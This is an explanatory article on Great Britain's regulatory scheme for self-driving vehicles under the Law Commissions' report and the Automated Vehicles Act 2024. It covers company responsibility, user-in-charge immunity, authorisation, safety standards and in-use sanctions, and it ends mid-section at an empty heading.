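# Authorised Self-Driving Entities and in-use regulation: the Law Commissions' scheme for automated vehicles in Great Britain

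## Why the Law Commissions moved responsibility from driver to company

An automated vehicle can drive itself for at least part of a journey with nobody controlling it or monitoring its driving. Great Britain's legal framework for such vehicles originated in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by two statutory law reform bodies, the Law Commission, which covers England and Wales, and the Scottish Law Commission (together, the Law Commissions). The report made 75 recommendations, and the UK Parliament enacted most of them in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (the AV Act). Under the scheme, a company, the Authorised Self-Driving Entity (ASDE), is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, and a regulator monitors vehicles on the road and can sanction the company. In late 2026, ministers still had to write many of the detailed regulations, and the authorisation regime was not yet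 in operation.

### The missing driver

British road traffic law places most of its duties on the person driving. If a car runs a red light or exceeds the speed limit, the police look for a driver to hold responsible. A separate body of law covers how manufacturers design and build vehicles. The same division exists internationally at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where one working party handles technical requirements for vehicles and another handles road safety. The Law Commissions pointed out that an automated driving system falls under both areas. It is vehicle equipment, and it also determines how the vehicle behaves in traffic.

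The Law Commissions decided against keeping the person in the driving seat liable for failing to watch the road. Their summary of *Automated Vehicles* (2022) draws on human factors research into what it calls the "problem of passivity". People find it harder to monitor a task than to perform it, and once their eyes and minds have left the road, they have little ability to respond to events. Liability would therefore punish people for missing hazards when the technology had made that close to inevitable.

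The Law Commissions therefore had to place responsibility on the company behind the vehicle, but they made it regulatory rather than criminal. When a self-driving vehicle does something that would be a crime if a human were driving, the regulator and the company aim to find out what happened and stop it happening again, in what the Law Commissions called a no-blame safety culture. Companies that mislead regulators would still commit a criminal offence, because the scheme depends on what companies disclose.

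### A review ahead of the technology

The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit that reports to the Transport Secretary, commissioned the review in 2018. It asked who should count as the driver or responsible person, how to divide civil and criminal responsibility where a human and a system share control, and whether the law needed new offences. The remit excluded privacy, land use, most of cybersecurity and the question of whether automation was desirable.

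Nobody had previously asked the Law Commissions to design law for a technology still in development, so they left more discretion to regulators and future policy makers than they thought a mature industry would need. The AV Act takes the same approach, and much of it consists of powers to make regulations later.

Three consultation papers preceded the joint report:

- The first, in November 2018, covered safety assurance, criminal and civil liability, and the adaptation of road rules. It drew 178 written responses.
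- The second, in October 2019, dealt with passenger services that run with no responsible person on board, and drew 109. It proposed to treat those services differently from freight and private vehicles. Many consultees found the distinctions too complex to apply, so the Law Commissions replaced them with a single licensing scheme for all vehicles that have no responsible human inside.
- The third, in December 2020, set out a full regulatory framework, including the move away from criminal enforcement of traffic rules. It drew 117.

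That makes 404 written responses, to which the Law Commissions added more than 350 meetings.

England and Scotland needed a joint review because road traffic law is partly devolved. The UK Parliament reserves most of it, including most offences in the Road Traffic Act 1988. But the offence of disobeying road signs and motorway speed limits are devolved in Scotland, as are certain civil traffic penalties in Wales. An immunity limited to reserved law would have protected a person in Scotland from a charge of dangerous driving, but not from a charge of disobeying a road sign, even though the software was driving. The Law Commissions did not think the public could understand such partial immunities, and they urged the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments to work together on a uniform scheme. Northern Ireland fell outside their remit and will need its own rules.

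### Where assistance ends and self-driving begins

Many cars on sale can already steer, brake and keep their distance. However good these features are, they only assist the driver, who must keep watching the road and remains fully responsible. Consultees wanted a clear line between systems that need a person's attention and those that do not.

The Law Commissions wanted a threshold for self-driving that a public authority could check. The industry usually uses the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an association of engineers, but a level expresses what the designer intended, and SAE itself accepts that no set of tests can conclusively verify it. The Law Commissions instead recommended that a feature should count as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without an individual monitoring the driving environment, the vehicle or the way it drives. Parliament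 adopted the idea in section 1 of the AV Act, under which a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Authorisation, the decision that a particular vehicle meets this self-driving test, moves responsibility to the company.

A person who does not have to monitor the driving may still have to take over if the vehicle issues a transition demand, a timed request to resume driving. The Law Commissions thought this compatible with self-driving on three conditions. The signal must be clear and must use vibration as well as light and sound, so that a deaf person looking away from the console will still notice it. The person must have enough time to regain awareness of the road; research reviews suggested that ten seconds may be adequate, though the Law Commissions found no clear evidence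 on the point. And if nobody responds, the vehicle must reduce the danger, at a minimum by coming to a controlled stop in its lane.

The harder dispute was whether users must respond to events when the system has not issued a transition demand. Under SAE's scheme, users are expected to react to an evident failure such as a tyre blow-out. German law requires a response to "obvious circumstances", and French law a response to emergency vehicles. The Law Commissions rejected all three exceptions. They noted that even fully attentive drivers often fail to recover from a blow-out, and that a person who has been told not to pay attention may be listening to loud music when a siren sounds. They accepted that a system need not be ready for a meteor strike or an aircraft landing on the motorway, but it must recognise when it cannot handle a flood or a fire engine, and then issue a transition demand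 or stop safely. This is demanding for developers because it requires them to design for the awkward but ordinary events they might most like to leave to the human.

### Three legal actors

With the driver gone, somebody has to take on each of the driver's duties. The Law Commissions divided them among three new legal actors.

The ASDE is the manufacturer or software developer that puts a vehicle forward for authorisation, or a partnership of the two. The Law Commissions first called it the Automated Driving System Entity in their consultation papers. Consultees objected that the safety of the system can't be separated from the safety of the vehicle, so the Law Commissions changed the name to reflect responsibility for the whole vehicle.

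The user-in-charge is, roughly, the human in the driving seat while a self-driving feature is engaged. If a car can drive itself only on motorways, the same person is its driver on the way to the motorway, its user-in-charge while it drives itself there, and its driver again at the exit.

Some features need no user-in-charge. A shuttle or robotaxi may carry only passengers, or travel empty, and for these journeys the law requires a licensed organisation, the no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operator. Its staff respond when the vehicle has a collision or meets a problem it cannot solve. They do not watch the road for the vehicle, because the Law Commissions reasoned that a vehicle that needed this would merely be driven remotely. The operator's duties also include maintenance and insurance, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), while the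 ASDE remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. One company may hold both roles.

### What the person in the driving seat still answers for

Section 46 of the AV Act sets three conditions for being a user-in-charge. The vehicle must have an authorised feature of the user-in-charge kind, that feature must be engaged, and the individual must be in the vehicle and in position to control it, but not controlling it. Someone who meets these conditions commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". The immunity covers offences from speeding and running red lights to causing death by dangerous driving, and it extends to penalty charges and to the vehicle's use of its lights and signals. If the vehicle creates a danger and then returns control, the person is still not liable for what results unless their own driving afterwards falls below the standard of a careful and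 competent driver.

For every other purpose the law treats the user-in-charge as the driver. They must hold a licence, be fit to drive, and stay awake and in the driving seat. They must also ensure that the vehicle is insured and roadworthy, that any load is secure and that children wear seat belts. The ban on using a mobile phone still applies. Parliament also made it an offence for a user-in-charge to engage the feature when it would be obvious to a competent and careful user that the vehicle's current state makes it dangerous. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, five if the dangerous state causes serious injury and life if it causes death.

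The immunity has four exceptions, all in section 48:

- The person has not taken over by the end of the transition period. From then on they answer for offences as a driver would, even if the vehicle is still moving under its own control.
- The person voluntarily leaves the vehicle where it has stopped or parked, and its position there is an offence.
- The vehicle enters or stays on a road without payment of a toll or charge.
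- The person has deliberately interfered with the vehicle's equipment so that the feature operates outside its authorised locations and circumstances, or knows that someone else has.

Parliament qualified the first and most important exception. Under section 7, ministers must make rules designed to ensure that a vehicle deals safely with a person who does not respond to a demand. If the vehicle breaches those rules, for example by continuing into a junction when it should have stopped, the person keeps the immunity for what follows from the breach. A user-in-charge who misses a demand can therefore be liable, but not for the company's failure.

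A person who relies on the immunity must prove that they were a user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out. To invoke the qualification about unsafe handling, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Proof could be difficult because much will depend on the vehicle's records of when the feature was engaged and when it issued a demand, which a motorist is unlikely to hold. Parliament gave more generous protection to people who rely in good faith on an authorisation that ministers have since suspended or withdrawn. The law treats them as though the authorisation were still in force if they could not reasonably have known of the change.

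The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals separately with compensation for injured people. The vehicle's insurer pays the victim directly, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

### The timetable, and the driver in the London robotaxi

The government accepted the main proposals of the joint report in August 2022, and the AV Act received royal assent on 20 May 2024. Ministers at the time hoped to see self-driving cars on the road in 2026. Their successors moved the date to the second half of 2027 at the earliest, as Auto Express reported in *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027*. The law firm CMS expects full implementation, including the authorisation regime, in the second half of 2027.

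Most of the intervening work is writing the detailed regulations. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence open from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, covered authorisation, transition demands, operator licensing, in-use regulation and sanctions, among other subjects. After the call closed, the Welsh Government (2025) reported that the responses were under review. The department plans a further consultation once it has drafted the framework, according to GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework*. A separate consultation on the Statement of Safety Principles, which will set the safety standard, closed on 9 September 2026.

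Two smaller parts of the Act are taking effect sooner. The transport minister Simon Lightwood laid regulations for passenger service permits before Parliament on 23 April 2026 (Lightwood 2026, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*), and they took effect on 15 May. Regulations restricting marketing terms such as "self-driving" to authorised vehicles come into force on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

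London's first service of this type uses neither the permits nor authorisation. On 3 September 2026 Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in Ford Mustang Mach-E cars running Wayve's driving system. Transport for London (TfL) approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. Every car has a licensed driver at the wheel. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, traced this to the legal route the companies took: TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, and private hire law requires a driver who is ready to intervene and stays legally responsible throughout. The driver therefore has none of the user-in-charge's immunity, and the car has no ASDE.

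The permit scheme would allow a trial with nobody at the wheel, but when the service launched, no operator in London had completed the first stage of an application. The government grants the permits, and needs TfL's consent for those in London. TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide, but in October 2026 the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recorded that TfL had given no publication date.

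## Who can become an Authorised Self-Driving Entity, and how a vehicle is authorised

Outside trials, a vehicle will need both type approval and authorisation before it may drive itself on roads in Great Britain. Type approval certifies that the vehicle's design meets technical standards. Authorisation gives the vehicle legal permission to drive itself and makes a named ASDE responsible for how it does so. A manufacturer can sell a car with type approval alone, but whoever sits in the driving seat is then an ordinary driver who must watch the road. The Department for Transport says the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which already grants type approval in Britain, will handle both stages.

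### Type approval

Type approval is largely an international system. Under a 1958 UNECE agreement, member countries write common regulations for vehicle systems and components and accept each other's approvals. Britain then requires approval of the whole vehicle. One UN regulation already covers a limited form of automation, lane keeping on motorways. In December 2021 Mercedes became the first manufacturer to obtain approval under it, from the German authority. In Britain, such an approval would satisfy only the first stage of the process.

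The Law Commissions also recommended a domestic route for automated vehicles that no UN regulation covers. It was for vehicles built for limited local use, such as a passenger service in one area, which could otherwise wait years for the UNECE countries to agree a standard. Wayve told them that an international route alone would inhibit early deployment. Insurers were warier, because Britain builds many cars for export and manufacturers might have to satisfy two diverging sets of rules. Section 91 of the AV Act lets ministers adapt the existing type approval rules, but the Act does not create a separate domestic scheme. The department has said it will tie the requirements for automated vehicles closely to the UN's work.

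Consultees persuaded the Law Commissions that the VCA should approve the whole vehicle with the automated driving system built into it. The third consultation paper had proposed approving the system separately, with the developer specifying the types of vehicle in which it could be installed. Five AI, a British developer of self-driving software, replied that such systems are highly sensitive to small changes, and that the position of a sensor affects what the system perceives. Other consultees pointed to braking performance and to the dirt that collects on sensors. The decision to approve the whole vehicle also led to the ASDE's change of name.

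A software developer can convert a car that somebody else made. Bus and lorry builders already use a multi-stage procedure, in which one firm obtains approval for an incomplete vehicle and another obtains approval for the finished vehicle. The Law Commissions thought developers could use this procedure too.

### Why approval is not enough

UN regulations set technical standards, but no international agreement specifies which road rules a self-driving vehicle must obey or who is liable when it breaks them. An amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic leaves those matters to domestic law. The law firm Burges Salmon supported a separate authorisation stage and compared it to how human driving is already regulated: countries cooperate on vehicle standards but set their own standards for drivers.

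Type approval also does not show whether a company is fit to take the driver's place. The ASDE must keep the vehicle safe and legal while it is in use, so the Law Commissions wanted the VCA to examine the company as well as the vehicle.

Authorisation must not repeat the technical checks, because the 1958 agreement forbids countries from demanding further tests or documents on matters that a UN approval already covers. The VCA may ask only about other matters, such as compliance with British traffic law and the company's ability to meet its obligations.

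The boundary between type approval and authorisation may soon move. A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems, expected to take effect in early 2027 if adopted, would make the manufacturer's safety management, its test methods and a structured safety case part of type approval. The Law Commissions had expected the safety case to be presented at authorisation. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, argued in its response to the government's 2025 call for evidence on safety principles that meeting the UN requirements would satisfy the safety requirements for authorisation. If ministers agreed, little would be left to assess at authorisation beyond compliance with British road rules and the fitness of the company. The Department for Transport has asked what evidence from type approval should support an authorisation decision, but has not decided.

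The Law Commissions first thought a feature that failed authorisation might still be used as driver assistance. Consultees pointed out that a vehicle designed to run without a driver might be unsafe with one, and might not even have a steering wheel. Under the final recommendations, refusing authorisation means only that the vehicle may not drive itself. If the VCA thought a vehicle with a foreign approval was unsafe in any mode, the UK would have to use the dispute procedure in the 1958 agreement, which begins with negotiation and ends in binding arbitration.

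### The self-driving test, feature by feature

A vehicle passes the self-driving test in section 1 of the AV Act if its makers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and it can do so safely and legally using that feature. Under the Act, "safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a vehicle can pass even if it might sometimes commit one.

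A vehicle passes or fails by reference to particular locations and circumstances. Engineers call the conditions in which a feature is designed to work its operational design domain. They might include a type of road, a maximum speed or the absence of snow. For every feature, the authorisation must specify:

- whether it needs a user-in-charge
- how it is switched on and off
- where and in what circumstances it passes the test

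Suppose a car can drive itself on motorways and can also park itself in certain car parks after everyone has got out. The authorisation would list two features. The motorway feature would need a user-in-charge, and would have to issue a transition demand if, for example, it began to snow and the feature could not handle snow. Because the parking feature would have nobody to hand over to, the VCA would have to be satisfied that it could cope alone when it reached the limits of its domain, and a licensed NUIC operator would have to oversee the manoeuvre.

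Responsibility depends on which feature is engaged, so Parliament required the authorisation to make it possible to tell which one, if any, is engaged at any moment. An authorisation can cover a single vehicle or every vehicle of a type.

### How safe a vehicle must be

The Law Commissions asked consultees to choose between three safety standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. The Commissions regarded the first as the most demanding and the third as the least.

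None of the three standards won a majority among the 89 respondents. Safer than average was chosen by 24, competent and careful by 22, and the standard based on fault by five. The other 38 proposed variations or something else. Five AI warned that a high initial standard would be impossible to reach, or to prove, before deployment, and would delay the benefits. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted the industry held to its own promises, with at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre on comparable roads. Transport for London thought all three standards were too low.

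The Law Commissions saw a particular problem with using the average human driver as a safety standard, because that average includes people who are drunk, drugged or disqualified. When such a person kills someone, society treats it as a crime, but a vehicle that met an average standard could cause the same death within its permitted tolerance. The Law Commissions still declined to choose a standard, because they thought ministers should decide which risks the public should accept. They recommended that the Transport Secretary publish a measurable standard that included a comparison with harm caused by human drivers in Great Britain.

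Parliament gave ministers less discretion, because section 2 of the AV Act requires a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to secure a level of safety at least equivalent to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without these vehicles. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement, and ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until it takes effect. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the government planned to lay the final version in 2027.

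The draft published in June 2026 contains ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. maintain control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
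8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits for which it is designed
10. suit the territory where it operates, so that any comparison with human drivers uses people who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the rules in comparable conditions

Most of these describe behaviour, which an examiner can test on a track, on the road or in simulation. In the consultation on the draft, the Department for Transport (2026) rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Small British trials will not produce enough data to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, local collision records are unreliable in places, and collision figures are available only after vehicles are on the road. The Law Commissions had also recognised the difficulty of gathering enough data, citing a RAND Corporation estimate that self-driving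 cars would have to cover 8.8 billion miles before anyone could be 95% confident that their death rate was 20% below the American average.

The department's approach assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will, collectively, be as safe as careful drivers. The department cited Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in the United States, but acknowledged that this was one operator in another country. Even if the finding is accurate, it mainly shows that a self-driving fleet can be safer than the average driver, which is a lower standard than the draft's.

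The department could also have set a standard higher than careful and competent. It set the draft at the minimum the Act allows, arguing that nobody had defined a higher standard and that the draft UN regulation uses the same benchmark. CIHT (2026), the professional body for highways and transportation, argued that matching careful drivers is not enough and that the vehicles should measurably reduce deaths and serious injuries. It also wanted explicit priority for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and an assessment of effects across the road network, where extra traffic could worsen congestion.

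ITS UK, the transport technology association, called the draft a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The sixth principle illustrates the need for these, because an examiner cannot observe one car improving road safety across Great Britain the way they can watch it brake for a cyclist.

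### What the company must show

Several firms may work on one self-driving vehicle. Waymo, for example, has run its passenger service in Phoenix with adapted Chrysler cars. The Law Commissions let the firms decide who should become the ASDE, but insisted on registering a single entity, so that regulators know whom to contact when something goes wrong and the firms cannot pass responsibility to one another. The Law Commissions also wanted the ASDE to have taken part in assessing the vehicle's safety, so that it could vouch for the evidence. Section 6 of the AV Act requires only that "a person" hold the role at all times, though regulations can add conditions.

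Those regulations must aim to ensure that an ASDE is of good repute, of good financial standing and competent to carry out its duties. The Department for Transport has suggested some of the evidence it might consider:

- for repute, criminal convictions and disciplinary action by other regulators
- for finances, audited accounts, credit ratings and any history of insolvency
- for competence, a documented safety management system that gives named roles clear responsibilities

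Smaller developers were most concerned about money. The Law Commissions had proposed that an ASDE should have enough money to respond to improvement notices, pay fines and organise a recall. Some consultees feared that small firms could not afford this. Five AI wanted the test to reflect how a company planned to sell or deploy its vehicles, and Oxbotica, another British developer, proposed insurance instead. The Law Commissions accepted that insurance could count in place of cash reserves, and the department has since taken the same view.

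Insurance could plausibly pay for a recall, but it is less likely to cover the routine software updates that the department also expects an ASDE to fund throughout a vehicle's life. If an ASDE collapsed and nobody replaced it, the vehicle would no longer meet an authorisation requirement, which is a ground for withdrawing its authorisation.

The applicant would set out its evidence in a safety case, a method long used in the nuclear, oil and rail industries. It would make claims about the system's safety and explain how evidence from trials and simulation supports each one. For instance, a company might claim that its car can join a motorway safely, and would have to show why its tests justify that claim. The Law Commissions wanted a senior person to sign the document and the VCA to review it independently. Sections 1 to 11 of the AV Act do not mention a safety case, so any requirement to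 submit one for authorisation will have to come from regulations.

The same sections omit the equality impact assessment that the Law Commissions recommended, in which companies would show how they had considered different groups inside and outside the vehicle. The Commissions cited early airbags, which endangered smaller passengers, including many women. Parliament addressed part of this concern by requiring ministers to make rules designed to ensure that disabled users can perceive a transition demand. The draft safety principles address unequal risks on the road, and public authorities remain bound by their general equality duty. Ministers could still require an assessment from the applicant, but the Act does not oblige them to.

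The Law Commissions also recommended that vehicles record their location. The UN lane-keeping regulation requires a record of when the system was switched on or off, but not where. If the car does not detect a minor collision, witnesses may be unable to give a time precise enough to match against that record. The Act leaves location recording, too, to authorisation requirements.

### Duties after authorisation

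An ASDE has general responsibility for ensuring that its vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. An unchanged vehicle can stop passing the test if road rules change, and the Highway Code changed 14 times between 2016 and 2019. The Law Commissions expected the ASDE to supply updates that keep the vehicle safe and legal, explain the limits of its features to users, and cooperate with regulators and collision investigators.

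Each authorisation takes effect when ministers enter it in a public register, which must name the ASDE. They must also record any later variation, suspension or withdrawal there. The department has asked what else the register should contain.

The Law Commissions recommended a right to appeal against a refusal. They thought applicants should have 12 weeks to use it, rather than the 14 days allowed for type approval, because they would need time to take legal advice and assemble technical arguments. Section 11 of the AV Act permits ministers to provide for reviews or appeals but does not require them to, which leaves applicants less certain about how to challenge a refusal. Companies that lose an existing authorisation against their will have appeal rights under Schedule 1.

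The largest open question is when a software update requires a new authorisation. Some changes clearly need approval. For example, an authorisation specifies where a feature may operate, so if a company wants its motorway feature to work on rural roads, ministers must vary the authorisation. They can do so only if they could have granted the varied version as a new authorisation.

An update that changes how the car drives on the same motorways is harder to classify. The authorisation might remain accurate even though the update had replaced the software that the VCA assessed. Requiring approval for each update would delay safety fixes, but leaving the decision to the company would let it judge whether its own changes mattered. In its 2025 call for evidence, the department asked for views on where to set the threshold for approval, but it had not proposed one.

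## How the in-use regulator monitors vehicles and sanctions companies

An authorised vehicle can start to drive unsafely or illegally after it goes into service, so the Law Commissions recommended an in-use regulator to measure how safely self-driving vehicles perform, investigate their traffic infractions, and make companies give users adequate information. Of the 63 consultees who answered a question about setting up such a scheme, 56 agreed and none disagreed.

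### One regulator or two

Two agencies of the Department for Transport share this kind of work for conventional cars. The VCA approves designs, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) deals with safety defects in vehicles on the road, issuing recall notices if necessary. The Law Commissions asked whether authorisation and in-use regulation should also go to separate bodies. Of 63 respondents, 29 wanted separate bodies, 15 wanted one, and 19 gave other answers. Supporters of separation worried about conflicts of interest. The National Engineering Policy Centre, for example, wanted to keep safety decisions away from the pressures it said were common in type approval. The Bar Council preferred a single body, because there were still few specialists in the field and, with two agencies, there could be problems that neither dealt with.

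The Law Commissions did not say which agency should regulate vehicles in use, so that ministers could move functions between agencies as they gained experience. The AV Act likewise gives the powers to the Transport Secretary and creates no new regulator. In its 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport said it did not expect the in-use regulator to be a single entity. It said the DVSA and the VCA would probably take on many of the main responsibilities, but not which agency would do what. Having two agencies would do little to prevent a conflict of interest if the VCA investigated vehicles it had authorised.

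### Comparing self-driving vehicles with human drivers

The Law Commissions saw measuring safety as central to the regulator's work but recognised that it would be difficult. Official statistics record road deaths reliably, but deaths are so rare that a small fleet could go years without one even if it drove badly. Minor collisions are much more common, so the regulator could use them to judge safety sooner, but the statistics on them are poor. A self-driving car that logged every minor collision could therefore look less safe than human drivers whose minor collisions went unrecorded.

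Better data on human drivers would help, but collecting it would mean monitoring them. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, said this should happen only with the driver's consent, for instance through the terms of an insurance policy that already tracks driving.

The regulator could also look at leading measures, which are warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt, such as traffic infractions. The Law Commissions wanted it to explore both these and lagging measures, which count harm. They also wanted it to consider crashes that happen just after a person takes over, or because a person wrongly believes the car is driving itself. A count limited to the time when the feature was engaged would leave out these crashes.

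Under section 38 of the AV Act, ministers must monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles, assess how far it is consistent with the Statement of Safety Principles, and publish a report every year. The first reporting year starts with the month in which the first authorisation takes effect. The duty concerns the fleet as a whole rather than individual vehicles, according to the Department for Transport's explanatory notes. Ministers can choose which measures to use. Section 38 does not mention human drivers, so the comparison with careful human drivers comes only from the Statement. Since the draft Statement has no numerical target, ministers may have to judge without an agreed figure whether the fleet meets that standard.

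Some of the data will come through type approval. The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems would require manufacturers to send the approval authority initial notifications, short-term reports and periodic reports about safety-relevant events. In Britain that authority is the VCA. The department wants to avoid making companies report the same things to different bodies.

### From speed camera to regulator

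A vehicle commits a traffic infraction if, while a self-driving feature is engaged, it does something that would be an offence or attract a penalty charge if a person were in control. Many driving offences depend partly on what the driver knew or intended, and the law firm Mills & Reeve warned the Law Commissions that such offences would be hard to apply to a company. Parliament responded by telling regulators to assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind.

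Infractions do not have to be dangerous. The bus company FirstGroup pointed out that a self-driving car straying into a bus lane could delay up to 100 people. Of 71 consultees, 53 agreed that the regulator should investigate all infractions. Even minor ones may be an early sign that something is wrong with the vehicle.

The Law Commissions used speeding to explain how a case would proceed:

1. A camera records a car at 37 mph in a 30 mph zone, and the police send a notice of intended prosecution to the registered keeper.
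2. The keeper replies that the self-driving feature was engaged and provides data to show it.
3. If the data supports this and the fault seems to lie with the vehicle, the police refer the case to the regulator.
4. The regulator asks the ASDE how and why the car was speeding. The council might, for instance, have recently lowered the limit from 40 mph without the company updating its map.
5. The regulator decides what to do. It might be satisfied with a corrected map, order the company to improve how it tracks changes to speed limits, or impose a penalty. The company can dispute both the infraction and the sanction.

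Consultees raised several problems with the second step. A keeper who was not in the car may not know whether it was driving itself. The Crown Prosecution Service thought the company would probably own the data and might refuse to release it. Five AI noted that it could be hard to tell whether the feature was engaged if the clocks in the car and the camera differed by a few seconds. Police Scotland suggested going directly to the manufacturer, which would avoid relying on the keeper's knowledge but would still depend on the company's records.

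The Law Commissions wanted the regulator to find out the cause first, rather than have the company automatically receive a fine like the £130 a human driver might have to pay. A fine of that size would mean little to a carmaker, and paying it would not show whether thousands of other cars had the same outdated map.

The Law Commissions expected most infraction cases to come from the police and local authorities, at least at first. A cyclist may have footage of a car pulling sharply in front of them but no way of knowing whether the car was driving itself. Companies may not know about some infractions. For example, a car that misses a new speed limit sign will not detect that it is speeding. The Department for Transport nevertheless expects companies to include infractions in their regular reports, and has asked how companies could identify them. Section 40 of the AV Act also allows ministers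 to require reports from the police, councils and other road authorities.

Parliament did not fully adopt the Law Commissions' recommendation that the regulator must investigate every infraction referred to it. Section 39 requires arrangements that ministers consider "effective and proportionate" for identifying incidents, enquiring into their causes and deciding whether to act. The department has said that not every infraction will warrant an investigation. Being selective would keep the workload manageable, but if the regulator set aside too many minor cases, it could miss the patterns they reveal together. A separate team of no-blame inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, with no power to impose sanctions.

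### Informing users

Existing product safety rules let authorities require warnings on a dangerous product or attach conditions to its marketing. The Law Commissions thought these powers were too narrow for self-driving vehicles. They wanted the regulator to be able to require an ASDE to give clear information to owners, users-in-charge and registered keepers throughout the vehicle's life.

The Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee, which advises the government, wanted users to pass a test as an extension to their driving licence. The Law Commissions thought it was too early for this, because nobody yet had the experience to base a standard test on. Under the AV Act, ministers can make user information a requirement of authorisation and sanction a company that does not provide it.

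### Why not prosecute the company?

Prosecutions can be slow and expensive, and their outcome is uncertain. The Law Commissions preferred a range of regulatory sanctions that could start with advice and become more severe if a company did not respond. They cited the 2006 Macrory report, a review of regulatory penalties, which argued that advice should normally come first but that companies take it more seriously when they know a sanction could follow. In the first consultation, 91 of 102 respondents agreed that a regulator should be able to impose a range of sanctions on the company.

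Some critics doubted that the sanctions would deter large companies. The RAC Foundation told the Law Commissions that a penalty might have little effect on a multinational. Cycling UK feared that regulators would hesitate to withdraw approval from a large operator once people relied on its service, which might leave dangerous vehicles on the road. Others objected to replacing prosecution at all. The Road Danger Reduction Forum wanted criminal charges when faulty vehicles caused death or injury, and Professors Phil Goodwin and John Parkin were among those who wanted to keep the option of charging companies and individuals.

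The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation questioned whether a regulator would have the investigatory powers and resources of the police, who also answer to elected representatives. Parliament has since provided search powers and let ministers charge companies fees that reflect the cost of regulation. However, fees from a handful of companies may not pay for many specialists in the early years.

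Developers had the opposite worry. Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, argued that even the best systems will sometimes make mistakes, and that regulators should penalise patterns of incidents rather than isolated ones.

The final scheme is closer to the developers' position, though companies can still be prosecuted for misleading regulators. Whether the scheme deters companies will depend heavily on how willing the regulator is to suspend a popular service. The AV Act makes it somewhat easier to intervene, because ministers can vary an authorisation instead of suspending all of it. If a robotaxi handled one type of junction badly, ministers could exclude those junctions and let the rest of the service continue.

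### The sanctions

The Department for Transport expects the regulator to begin with advice, warnings and discussion. If these fail or would not be enough, the AV Act provides four types of formal sanction. In the table, a "requirement" is one that ministers have imposed through authorisation or operator licensing.

| Sanction | When ministers can use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance notice (section 34) | An ASDE or NUIC operator has breached a requirement, or an ASDE's vehicle has committed a traffic infraction | Orders the company to take steps to prevent a repeat |
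| Redress notice (section 35) | The same, if road users have suffered loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance as a result | Orders the company to put things right or compensate for them |
| Monetary penalty notice (section 36) | The same as for a compliance notice, or the company has failed to comply with an earlier notice | Orders the company to pay a sum, which can grow daily while a failure continues |
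| Variation, suspension or withdrawal of authorisation (section 8) | The ASDE agrees, or there has been a breach or infraction, or the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test everywhere it is authorised | Restricts, pauses or ends the vehicle's permission to drive itself |

Redress notices are meant for harm that insurance does not cover. Insurers will compensate people injured by a self-driving vehicle, but not bus passengers who lose time because cars keep blocking a bus lane. The Law Commissions pointed to the energy sector, where three companies paid £10.5 million into a redress fund after a power cut in August 2019.

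As the table shows, ministers can legally withdraw an authorisation after a single infraction, but they are unlikely to do so for a car that once drove at 37 mph in a 30 mph zone. The department says the regulator will consider how serious the incident was, what caused it, whether it has happened before and whether the company has previously broken the rules. It also says the regulator will follow existing legal principles requiring it to act proportionately and consistently.

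If ministers only suspect that there are grounds for action, they can suspend or temporarily vary the authorisation while they investigate, but they cannot withdraw it.

In the Act, Parliament changed the Law Commissions' list of sanctions. It added the power to vary an authorisation, left warnings to informal practice, and omitted restorative conferences, in which company managers would meet the people affected by an incident, such as a bereaved family. The Law Commissions had been impressed by an Australian case in which insurance managers visited Aboriginal communities where their company had mis-sold policies. The company then agreed to compensate customers and pay for financial education. British regulators could still suggest such a meeting.

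The Law Commissions also wanted the in-use regulator to be able to suspend an authorisation quickly but only to recommend its withdrawal. The authority that had granted the authorisation would make the final decision. The Act gives the powers to suspend and withdraw to the Transport Secretary, so any check by one body on another will depend on how the department divides the work between its agencies.

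### Who decides how to fix a fault

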